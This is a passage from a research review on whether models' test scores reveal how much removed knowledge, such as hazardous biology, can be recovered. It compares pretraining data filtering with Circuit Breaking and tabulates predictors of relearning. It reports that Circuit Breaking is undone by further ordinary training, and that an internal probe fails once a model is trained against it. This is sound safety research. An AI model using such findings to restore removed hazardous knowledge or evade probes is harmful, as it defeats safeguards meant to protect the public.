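In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) compared unlearning with keeping the material out of the training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered out documents with terms related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. They trained other models on everything, then applied Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up.

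On a multiple-choice test of the filtered knowledge, the models with Circuit Breaking scored lower than the filtered models, so by output alone they seemed to know less. After further training of all the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models with Circuit Breaking soon regained the knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also improved much more slowly during training on text about the removed subject, which ran for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

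The contrast roughly shows how models behave when there is little to recover. It probably overstates the effect of missing memories alone, because the filters erred on the side of removing too much. The filtered models may have lacked background knowledge that helps in learning the subject. A matched untaught model for a savings test should have that background. The filtered models could also still use information in the prompt.

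### What output can still predict

These comparisons understate how well output scores predict recovery because they use models with nearly the same scores. Over the full range, output scores must have some predictive value, since a model that still answers 90% of the old questions needs less retraining than one that answers none. A plateau above the reference level is also direct evidence of retention, but a low plateau does not establish erasure.

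Accuracy weakly predicts recovery even among unlearned models near the guessing level. Across the ten methods that Xiao and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between accuracy before and after retraining is about 0.1 for cybersecurity and 0.3 for biology. Much of the variation near the guessing level is noise, which lowers such correlations. Answer probabilities avoid some of this noise, and they were the best predictor for single facts in Song and colleagues' study, though only slightly better than chance. Log-odds or repeated sampling might also predict recovery better than accuracy does for whole models.

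There is less evidence from incidental decay, but it also indicates that models with similar outputs can retain different amounts of what they learned. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on old questions rose a little during continued training, while the accuracy that brief retraining could restore fell slightly. The speech models of Plantinga and colleagues kept a trace of German that was barely detectable in their output, but it reduced the steps needed to relearn the language by only about 14%. That is a much smaller advantage than the near-complete recovery of the unlearned image classifiers. Incidental decay may erase more than unlearning does, but the tasks and tests differ too much to be sure.

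So far, the weight distance and the access score have predicted recovery only in deliberately unlearned models. To test them on incidental decay, researchers could save a model at several points along a plateau, measure both quantities in each saved version, and retrain every version in the same way. Continued training usually keeps changing the weights during a plateau, so the behavior might become harder to restore even while the decay curve stays flat.

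| Measure before retraining | Setting | Success at predicting recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the reference level | Unlearned image classifiers | Failed: later accuracy ranged from about 50% to nearly 100% |
| Accuracy near the guessing level | Unlearned language models | Weak: correlations of about 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Probability of the right answer | Single facts in unlearned language models | Slightly better than chance (58%, with 50% for guessing) |
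| Distance from the original weights | Unlearned image classifiers | Good in plots of about a dozen methods, with no correlation reported |
| Barrier between old and new weights | Unlearned image classifiers | Less reliable than distance |
| Position on the path to the backdoored model | Cleaned image classifiers | Separated exact purification from less durable methods |
| Internal access score | Unlearned language models | −0.70 with steps to recover, +0.35 with extra recovery, +0.18 among models that seem to have forgotten |
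| Internal access score | Single facts in the same models | No better than chance |
| Internal access score after training against it | Unlearned language models | Failed: the score fell and recovery rose |
| Similarity of internal activity | Language models after many removals | Good, but low similarity went with general collapse |
| Share of the change in minor components | Unlearned language models | Promising: methods that target them regained 4 to 12 points in two tests, against 23 to 41 for basic methods |
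| Accuracy on old questions | Incidental decay in a language model | Failed in one experiment: accuracy rose while restorable accuracy fell slightly |
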